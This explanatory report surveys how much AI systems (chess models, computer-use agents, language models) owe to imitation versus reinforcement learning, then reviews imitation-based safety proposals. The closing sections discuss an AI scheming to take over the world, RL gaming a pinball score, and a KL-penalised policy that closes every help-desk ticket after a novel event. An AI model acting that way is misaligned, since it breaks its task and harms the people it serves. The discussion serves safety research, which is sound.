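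A model can play better than the people it imitates for the same reason a classifier can beat its labellers, which is that a majority vote cancels out individual errors. Suppose 101 players each independently choose a good move over a bad one 60% of the time. The majority will choose the good move about 98% of the time. A model that copies these players and picks moves at random according to its probabilities will also choose the bad move 40% of the time, but if it always plays its most probable move, it will make the majority's choice.

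A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and close to zero the model nearly always plays its favourite move. The table applies this to two made-up positions:

| What the players do | Good move at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
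|---|---|---|---|
| 40% find the good move, and 12% choose each of five bad ones | 40% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% find the good move, and 70% fall for the same trap | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |

In the first chess position, most players go wrong, but they choose different bad moves, so the good move is still the most common choice. In the second, they share a mistake, like labellers who all label huskies as wolves, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat that mistake almost every time.

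Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact copy of the players' average behaviour can't beat the best of them at temperature 1. If the k players are equally represented and their expected scores are R₁ to R_k, the copy's expected score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

and an average can't exceed its largest member. In their experiments, the models indeed surpassed their players only at low temperatures. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average. Most of that came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

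The model trained on players up to 1500 probably had less to gain because its players' errors were less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found less variety in the stronger groups' moves, but could measure it only in positions that come up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. They stress that removing errors doesn't produce solutions that no human expert could find. A vote can only choose among moves that players already make fairly often, a limit AlphaGo Zero didn't have.

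### Recording people at their computers

An agent that operates a computer has much the same problem as NitroGen. It looks at a screen and chooses a key press or mouse movement, and each choice changes what it sees next.

To collect demonstrations for *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that runs in the background on people's own computers and records the screen, mouse and keyboard. Annotators carried out tasks in about 140 applications and 190 websites, then described what they had been trying to do. The resulting dataset contains 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

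The raw recordings need a lot of processing, since one task can contain thousands of tiny mouse movements. Software merges these into actions such as "click here" or "type this text", and pairs each action with a picture of the screen just before it. For a click, the picture has to come from before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer would already be over the right button, and the model would learn to click wherever the pointer was.

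A model trained by plain cloning on these pairs completed only 4.4% of tasks in OSWorld, a standard test that uses ordinary desktop programs. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write out the reasoning that might have led to each of the annotators' actions and look for their mistakes. They did not train the model on the mistaken steps, but the reasoning for later steps could include noticing and correcting the error, so the training data contained examples of recovery. With this and other changes, their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test.

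Recordings of this kind are still scarce. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes about 55 hours of expert desktop video, which it calls the largest open collection. Private efforts are much bigger. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* applies the Minecraft method to general computer use. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. It then trained a model on part of this video to predict the next key press or mouse movement. In early tests, models trained on the machine-labelled video controlled the mouse better than models trained on the contractors' recordings but typed worse, which the company blames on labelling errors.

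In April 2026 Meta told its employees in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally capture images of their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that Meta wanted the data because its models were good at coding and research but struggled with things like dropdown menus. More than 1,800 workers signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered in June that staff across the company could see the recordings, including private conversations. A manager said the data had not been used in Meta's latest models, while a senior executive reportedly called it more useful than expected.

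### What rewards add

A program can check the results of many computer tasks, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, so developers can use RL on these tasks, as they do for code.

Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes in unusual detail how imitation learning and RL are combined. The model sees only the screen and uses only a mouse and keyboard. It first learns from demonstrations by people and by other models. The human demonstrations include work in specialised engineering and 3D design software, where an agent would rarely find the right steps by chance. The model is then trained with RL on tasks drawn from a pool of about 40,000. Alibaba runs the model on each task eight times beforehand and keeps the task only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because, as with GRPO, identical results provide no training signal.

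In the last round of training, RL raised the score on a separate set of tasks modestly, from 0.734 to 0.770, and the model already had most of its ability when RL began. But this gain doesn't measure the full influence of rewards, because Alibaba repeats the whole process several times. After each round it looks for tasks the model still can't do, collects new demonstrations of them from people and improved teacher models, and starts again with a fresh copy of an earlier model. So what one model learns through practice can affect the demonstrations the next one copies.

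Other developers rely on machine demonstrations even more. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes fine-tuning on filtered recordings of agents at work, followed by RL. *CUA-Lite* (2026) describes training a small Alibaba model on recordings of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed. The small model's success rate rose from 22.6% to 44.8% on desktop tasks, and from 4.4% to 60.0% in a web browser. As in Moonshot's rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a program selected which attempts to copy by checking their results.

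### From clicking to programming

Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on the revised OSWorld test, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. On a newer test with much longer tasks, Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less than Alibaba about how they train their agents. Standard Intelligence describes the usual method as fine-tuning on screenshots annotated by contractors, then RL in a practice environment for each kind of task. Alibaba broadly follows this method.

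Leading agents are also moving away from using a computer as people do. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now recommends having its models write short programs that combine clicks with direct commands to the computer. The paper compares this approach with mouse and keyboard control on 82 of the longer tasks, without retraining the models. All eight models tested did better when they wrote programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 46.3% of the tasks this way, up from 36.6% with mouse and keyboard, and needed a third as many steps.

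An agent that can use both a command line and a mouse and keyboard won't automatically choose well between them. When Alibaba gave Qwen-CUA a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard, it took fewer steps, but its score on one test fell from 58.7% to 55.1%, apparently because it switched between them at the wrong moments. Screen recordings of office workers won't help much with this. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, GPT-6 Astra updated 29 customer records with a single 64-line program, while most people would have opened the records one by one. The model could have learned to write such a program from code that people published, but recordings of ordinary office work usually wouldn't show anyone choosing to use one for that task.

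## How much of a finished system comes from imitation

All seven kinds of system use imitation somewhere, but they copy different things and differ in what training comes afterwards.

| Case | Who or what the system copies | Sense of imitation | What training follows | Do the best systems exceed the people they copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled perception and translation | Labellers, transcribers and translators, increasingly by way of other models | Broad | Often rewards for accuracy or judged quality | Sometimes, in translation |
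| Language-model pretraining | Millions of writers, plus some models | Broad | Fine-tuning, RL and distillation | They can, since predicting text can be harder than writing it |
| Later language-model training | Contractors at first, now mostly models | Broad | RL on preferences and checkable results | Yes, in some mathematics |
| Training on other models' output | Stronger or specialist models | Narrow if the student copies actions, otherwise neither | Often nothing, sometimes RL | They copy no person directly |
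| Self-driving cars | Drivers | Narrow | Corrections and RL in simulation | Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver |
| Robot arms | Remote operators and people wearing sensors or cameras | Narrow | Corrections and practice with rewards | In speed, on a few tasks |
| Games and computer use | Players and computer users, increasingly other models | Narrow | Self-play or RL | Yes in Go, by a wide margin |

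Imitation matters most where attempts take a lot of time or money, or where success is hard to score, as with robot arms. Neither problem applies to Go programs and walking robots, so they can learn without human demonstrations.

Developers who use both imitation and reinforcement learning usually start with imitation, so that some of the model's later attempts succeed and can be rewarded. The order can also be reversed. For example, DeepSeek's final model imitates specialist models that learned from rewards.

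A system can learn to outperform the people it copied without rewards. Chess models trained only on the games of 1000-rated players played better than those players.

These seven cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what fraction of deployed systems use imitation. Cornelisse and colleagues call imitation dominant in driving research, and Xu and colleagues say the same of robots, but these are specialists' judgements rather than counts. Anyone counting would also have to decide how to classify a system like Cohere's translator, which is trained in five stages. There is more evidence on how much of a single system comes from imitation.

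### Bits from text and bits from scores

One measure is how much information each kind of training supplies. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries on average 1 bit of information when half of the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when 10% pass and 0.08 bits when 1% pass. The amount falls because the developer can more easily guess the result in advance.

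In pretraining, every token provides a training signal. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text.

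Suppose a model writes 30,000 tokens to solve a problem and then receives a pass or a fail. The same number of tokens in pretraining would supply about 90,000 bits:

| Training on 30,000 tokens | Information | Pretraining supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90,000 bits | – |
| RL, half of attempts pass | 1 bit | 90,000 times as much |
| RL, 1% of attempts pass | 0.08 bits | About 1.1 million times as much |

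RL also uses more compute per token, roughly 10 operations per parameter compared with 6, which raises the middle ratio to about 150,000. This is consistent with Ord's estimate that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute when attempts are longer than 10,000 tokens. For agentic tasks that take a million tokens, he puts the figure nearer a millionth.

These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that training may not reach them. A score for partial success can also carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment is relevant to almost nothing, while whether a program passed its tests is nearly always relevant to programming.

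A few bits can also change behaviour completely. A help-desk system that followed the 29-character instruction "Close every ticket unanswered" would ignore everything it had learned from the clerk about what to do.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes training only 13 numbers in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. These numbers occupy 26 bytes and control small, fixed patterns of change across the network. Training them with RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers reached only 83%. The GSM8K gain may be smaller than it looks, since the paper elsewhere lists a starting score of 88% for this model. But across six mathematics tests the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

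Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on demonstrations has to absorb irrelevant details along with useful ones, because nothing marks which is which, whereas a reward picks out what correlates with success. Their result also suggests that the model already had most of its mathematical ability before RL, because 26 bytes is too small to hold it. RL must have changed how the model used that ability.

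Measuring imitation's share by compute gives a very different result from measuring it by information. RL's share of training compute has grown from about 1% in the first reasoning models to perhaps half in Grok 4. Cursor says its own additional training, including RL, accounts for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5.

### What a model could already do

Neither measure shows how much RL changes what a model does. Researchers have tried to find out by giving the original model, usually called the base model, many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

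1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raised its success rate to 90%, a user who asks once would see a large improvement, but a researcher who allows 256 attempts would see little difference.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this method on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The results below are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

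| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, while a model trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

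Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, since wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The programming results show the same pattern, and a guess would rarely pass all the tests in those problems. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

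Later studies found much the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a larger Qwen model's score on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model's default answer got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the model's early improvement came from learning to format answers correctly, though 2,000 more training steps produced a modest gain in reasoning.

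On this evidence, RL mostly selects among solutions that the model learned to write by predicting text. Imitation therefore accounts for much of what the model can do, but not necessarily for how it behaves. For example, RL can take a trick that the base model learned in pretraining but uses only once in 200 attempts, and make it the usual response.

### Results that point the other way

ProRL, a 2025 study from Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles and programming. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL concluded that prolonged RL can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

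*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to partly pretrained models and found that it improved GSM8K scores with both one attempt and 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL improved only the one-attempt score. But 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a model's limits. In one of the comparisons below, an RL-trained model was almost nine points ahead at 64 attempts but had no lead at 256.

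Tasks with several dependent steps may leave RL more to add. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model on 100 questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the second search depends on what the first one finds. They gave each version of the model 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches in each:

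| Version | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Original model | 77 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate 200 expert searches | 73 |
| RL on the same 200 training problems | 81 |

RL gained five questions and lost one. If each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence for a new ability. The gap between RL and imitation is more convincing, since the RL-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model couldn't and missed only one that it solved. Even so, Zhai and colleagues describe RL as shifting the model towards strategies it already had, with most of the improvement coming from how it used the passages it found.

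The largest gain in this group came from combining RL with some imitation. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems before starting RL. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that training can extend what a model can solve, but not that rewards did so alone.

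### What would reconcile the results

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of RL depends on what the model can do beforehand, and tests this on a task simple enough to control. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 52718 into 27185 and then 57185. Qu taught small models each operation separately, gave some of them examples that combined the two, and then used the same RL procedure on all of them. For one Qwen model, the results on new combinations were:

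| Training before RL | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | 64 attempts, before RL | 64 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

A model that never succeeded learned nothing, even though it could carry out both operations perfectly. One that succeeded occasionally improved on both measures and became able to solve problems that had been out of practical reach. When the model already succeeded often, most of the improvement was in the first attempt, as in Yue and colleagues' results. A model from Google's Gemma family went from no successes on the test problems to 47.6%, but according to the training records, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began,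 which was enough for it to start learning.

These are toy problems and very small models, but they suggest how both sides could be right. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any study to detect. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. One could say that RL only made an existing solution more likely, or that it created an ability that nobody could have used before.

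RL couldn't start with that 20-step problem, but it could start with five-step problems, which the model would solve once in 32 attempts, and move on to longer ones as the model improved. A long training run on varied tasks might therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve in a way that a few hundred training steps on one kind of problem would not.

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so they may be weak evidence about the strongest systems. Epoch AI holds that more RL does enable tasks that earlier models couldn't do, however many attempts they made or however long they reasoned. Its examples are many of the long software tasks in tests run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If so, what the base model can do given many attempts is a poor guide to what the finished system can do on long tasks.

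### Changes in the weights

If RL only adjusts a system built by imitation, one might expect it to leave most of the network's weights unchanged, and early measurements seemed to show this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and related preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

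*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a more careful test of whether two stored numbers are equal. The gap remained. RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The two ProRL models were at the low end of the RL range, at 36% and 38%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that RL changes more of the weights as training continues.

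Much of the weights' apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store these weights in a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a training signal at every step, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. A typical RL step is about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after some 650 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small movements accumulate.

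Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that separate RL runs on the same base model tend to change the same regions of the network, even with different data and algorithms, so the pretrained network partly determines where RL makes changes. But the share of unchanged weights doesn't measure how much imitation survives, because it depends on the storage format and the step size, and because a very small change can have a large effect, as Morris and colleagues' result with 13 numbers shows.

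### Changes in the written reasoning

Changes are easier to interpret in what the model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters before and after RL, on 120 problems from a mathematics competition:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Average length of response, in tokens | 3,248 | 6,504 |
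| Uses of "Wait" per response | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Different openings in 16 responses | 15.6 | 3.2 |

The model also began to open its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". The opening affected the score, though these habits look superficial. When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and let it write the rest, its score rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from RL.

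In a further experiment, the base model wrote each response while the RL-trained model ran alongside it. Where the two models preferred different next tokens, about 4% of tokens, the program inserted the RL-trained model's choice. This hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems in one attempt, recovering about 90% of the gain from RL. In a sample of its successful solutions, three-quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording, so it isn't clear which ones made the difference. Copying the RL-trained model's visible habits by rule didn't work. The base model's score fell to 4.5% when it was forced to write "Wait" at places where the RL-trained model often wrote it.

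With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%, which again fits Yue and colleagues' account. The hybrid solved 67.5%, so the RL-trained model's choices were more useful than its own 61.4% suggests, perhaps because the hybrid kept more of the base model's variety.

The base model, which was trained only to predict text, writes 96% of the hybrid's answers by length. The other 4% consists of inserted tokens, each of which changes what the base model writes next. Without them, the hybrid would lose almost half of its first-attempt successes. An imitator can therefore write almost all of a response even when reward training determines its outcome.

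## Safety proposals that rely on imitation

Safety proposals based on imitation rest on the argument that a system that does only what a person would do in its place will cause a catastrophe only if a person would, which rules out most of the catastrophes people fear from AI. For this to work, the person's example must determine what the system does, and not only how it sounds.

### The copycat

The simplest proposal is a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Christiano describes it in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from his blog on AI control. Since a user is never in the machine's position, Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control. The user's commands then have the same format as the machine's, and the copycat learns to predict them from its own sensors. He thinks its main advantage is that it "never does anything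 you wouldn't do". It won't work out an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to list the catastrophes it should avoid.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the argument to very capable imitators. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor copy of a person, and imitation learning trains systems to be good copies. The argument covers extinction rather than ordinary harm, since a faithful copy of a dishonest salesman would still cheat customers.

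### Why the closest copy can be useless

Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that most machines can't copy a person exactly. He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

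One way to choose the best copy is to minimise the KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's:

| What the robot does | Chance that the robot and the person do the same thing | KL(robot ‖ person) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 |
| Stacks slowly half the time | 2.5% | Infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite |

The person fails one time in 20, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln 20. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that ever does has an infinite divergence, which makes the robot that always fails the closest copy.

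The cloning loss leads to the same result. It averages over the person's actions, and the robot can't reduce its loss on the 95% that are fast successes, so it can only make the failures more likely. A discriminator, as in adversarial imitation, would also favour the failing robot. From one attempt, it could distinguish the failing robot from the person 97.5% of the time, and the slow robot from the person every time.

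The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that an imperfect imitator isn't guaranteed to do only what the user would do, and that the user wouldn't want that guarantee anyway. A developer could measure similarity only by whether the blocks stay up, but choosing that measure is close to writing a reward. Christiano considers it sensible to maximise a score instead, though he still wanted to fix direct imitation.

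Language models are less restricted than the robot because they can output any word a person can. But they can face a similar choice when their abilities differ from a person's. If mathematicians usually solve a problem with a short proof that a model can't find, the model may have to choose between the kind of wrong answer people sometimes give and a correct proof so long that nobody would write it.

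### Meeting halfway

Christiano's suggested fix, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to demonstrate in a way the machine can match. He describes a game with three players. Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system, and Eva is a second AI system that tries to tell their work apart. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as well as he can while still completing the task every time.

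In the block example, Eva soon learns that anyone who stacks quickly must be Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds, a speed Arthur can match. Hugh never knocks the blocks over on purpose, so Arthur can no longer pass for him by knocking them over. The robot therefore learns to stack slowly and reliably. Adversarial imitation already has an imitator like Arthur and a judge like Eva, but its demonstrator doesn't adapt as Hugh does.

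*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the same idea to the video game in which only the human could collect stars. The human sees that Eva uses stars to identify the human player, stops collecting them, and tries to score well in other ways. Eva then trains again. Christiano notes that researchers probably do something like this already by choosing tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

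Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Eva also has to be good enough to recognise success, and Hugh has to understand her criteria well enough to adjust to them. Christiano suggests giving Hugh detailed feedback, making Eva's model easy to inspect, or training her to explain her judgements.

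Once Arthur is in use, Hugh would check its decisions only occasionally. For each check, Arthur would pause before acting, Hugh would give his own answer without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which answer was Hugh's. Any planning for results comes from Hugh, because Arthur never receives a reward for what happens in the world. Christiano therefore thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely.

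### Copying a person who has help

A system that imitates one person may not be capable enough for difficult work, such as designing an economic policy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which the system learns from a person who has several copies of it as assistants. Given a hard question, the person breaks it into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system is then trained to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person has better assistants and can answer harder questions. *Imitative amplification*, the version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), trains the system only to imitate the person who has access to it.

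In one of the 2018 experiments, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the system has to output where a number ends up after the rule is applied up to 64 times. It can look up the result of applying the rule once. One can split a question about 64 applications into two about 32, and so on, so answers to questions about fewer applications help produce training targets for questions about more.

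The system learned this task and four others almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question. A short program split the questions in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break up messy real problems.

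If the process works, the final system approximates a very large team of copies of the person. If everyone on the team delegates to ten assistants, three levels of delegation involve 1,110 assistants. Nobody has seen a team like this work, so the claim that the system does only what a person would do becomes a prediction about how the team would behave. Because the system trains only on the team's answers, it may also learn to produce them by a completely different method.

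Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead use the team to define a reward and train the system to maximise it. The team would be a more capable judge than an ordinary reward model, but the system would no longer be an imitator.

### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could also avoid actions a human wouldn't take by asking the person it imitates what to do whenever it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps many models of the person and updates their weights as it sees more of the person's choices. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models with the most weight gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

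Suppose three models of the help-desk clerk are still plausible:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the standard reply | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Phone the customer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Close the ticket without answering | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | – | 0.15 |

If any of the three models is correct, the imitator won't choose an action on its own more often than the clerk would. Model C alone can't make it close tickets unanswered, because the other two models rule that out.

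Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help only rarely as time goes on, and that events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator's control remain unlikely under the imitator's. Earlier guarantees, such as DAgger's, assume that the learner can restart the same task and practise it repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also covers a learner that cannot start over after a mistake.

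In a simulated test, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who left if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client, it asked the agent for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The proven upper limit on the number of requests is roughly 10⁵⁰ when all the models start with equal weight, which is far too high to be useful for this test.

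The guarantee also requires one of the models to match the demonstrator exactly. The test was designed to meet this condition, but Cohen and colleagues admit that a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real person. If all the leading models share a mistake, the imitator will make it too, without querying the demonstrator. The method also takes too much computation to use on anything like a language model without approximation.

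### Choosing among a person's better actions

A quantilizer uses a score, but selects only from actions the demonstrator might take. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a quantilizer with setting q as one that ranks the demonstrator's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. It follows that

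probability of an action ≤ the demonstrator's probability / q

If harms that the score overlooks cost k on average when the demonstrator acts, they cost at most k/q when the quantilizer acts.

The help-desk clerk never closed a ticket unanswered, so no quantilizer based on those records would do it either. But suppose the clerk had done so once in 1,000 tickets:

| q | Tickets closed unanswered | Customers phoned | Average score |
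|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Setting q to 0.2 gives most of the benefit with little risk. Below that, the score keeps rising while the service gets worse, so a company that looked only at the score would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also asks where a trusted set of actions would come from.

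Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, video pinball, a program could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. RL exploited the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the real aim. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee on harm applied. The guarantee needs a limit on how much good the score can leave out, because otherwise rare large benefits could hide frequent harms in the demonstrator's average.

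Two ordinary practices can quickly remove the protection. If a system selects from the better half of a person's actions at each of 20 steps, it can make a whole course of action 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the person would. Similarly, a developer who fine-tunes a model on its best 10% of attempts, then repeats this on the new model's attempts, has selected the top 1% of the original behaviour, and five rounds select the top 0.001%. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

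### Rewards with a KL penalty

InstructGPT's method, RL with a penalty for drifting from a fixed model, can also serve as a safety measure. If the fixed model imitates people, the penalty lets the system pursue a reward while staying fairly close to human behaviour. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the imitator as a starting belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that revises it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers rewards from human preferences and checkable answers, but that practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate it.

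The ideal policy only reweights the imitator's probabilities, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives, so an action that the imitator gives zero probability stays at zero. For other actions, the protection depends on the total divergence allowed. A policy that always does something the imitator does with probability p has a divergence of at least ln(1/p). A limit of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) therefore allows the policy to adopt behaviour that the imitator shows once in about 22,000 runs, and a limit of 20 nats allows behaviour that it shows once in 485 million.

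Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. Suppose an imitator is trained on a clerk who would never delete a customer's account, but it isn't certain of this and gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. A policy that also gives deletion a probability of 0.1%, and otherwise matches the imitator, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the clerk.

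The problem is worst in new situations. Suppose an imitator is trained on years of the clerk's records, during which the office never flooded. The records are equally consistent with the clerk always behaving normally and with the clerk behaving normally until the first flood and then closing every ticket. A careful predictor gives the second hypothesis less weight because it takes longer to describe, but still gives it some. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, that weight is about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. After a flood, an RL policy could close every ticket from then on for a total penalty of about 14 nats. The penalty doesn't grow with the number of tickets because, once the policy has switched, the imitator predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

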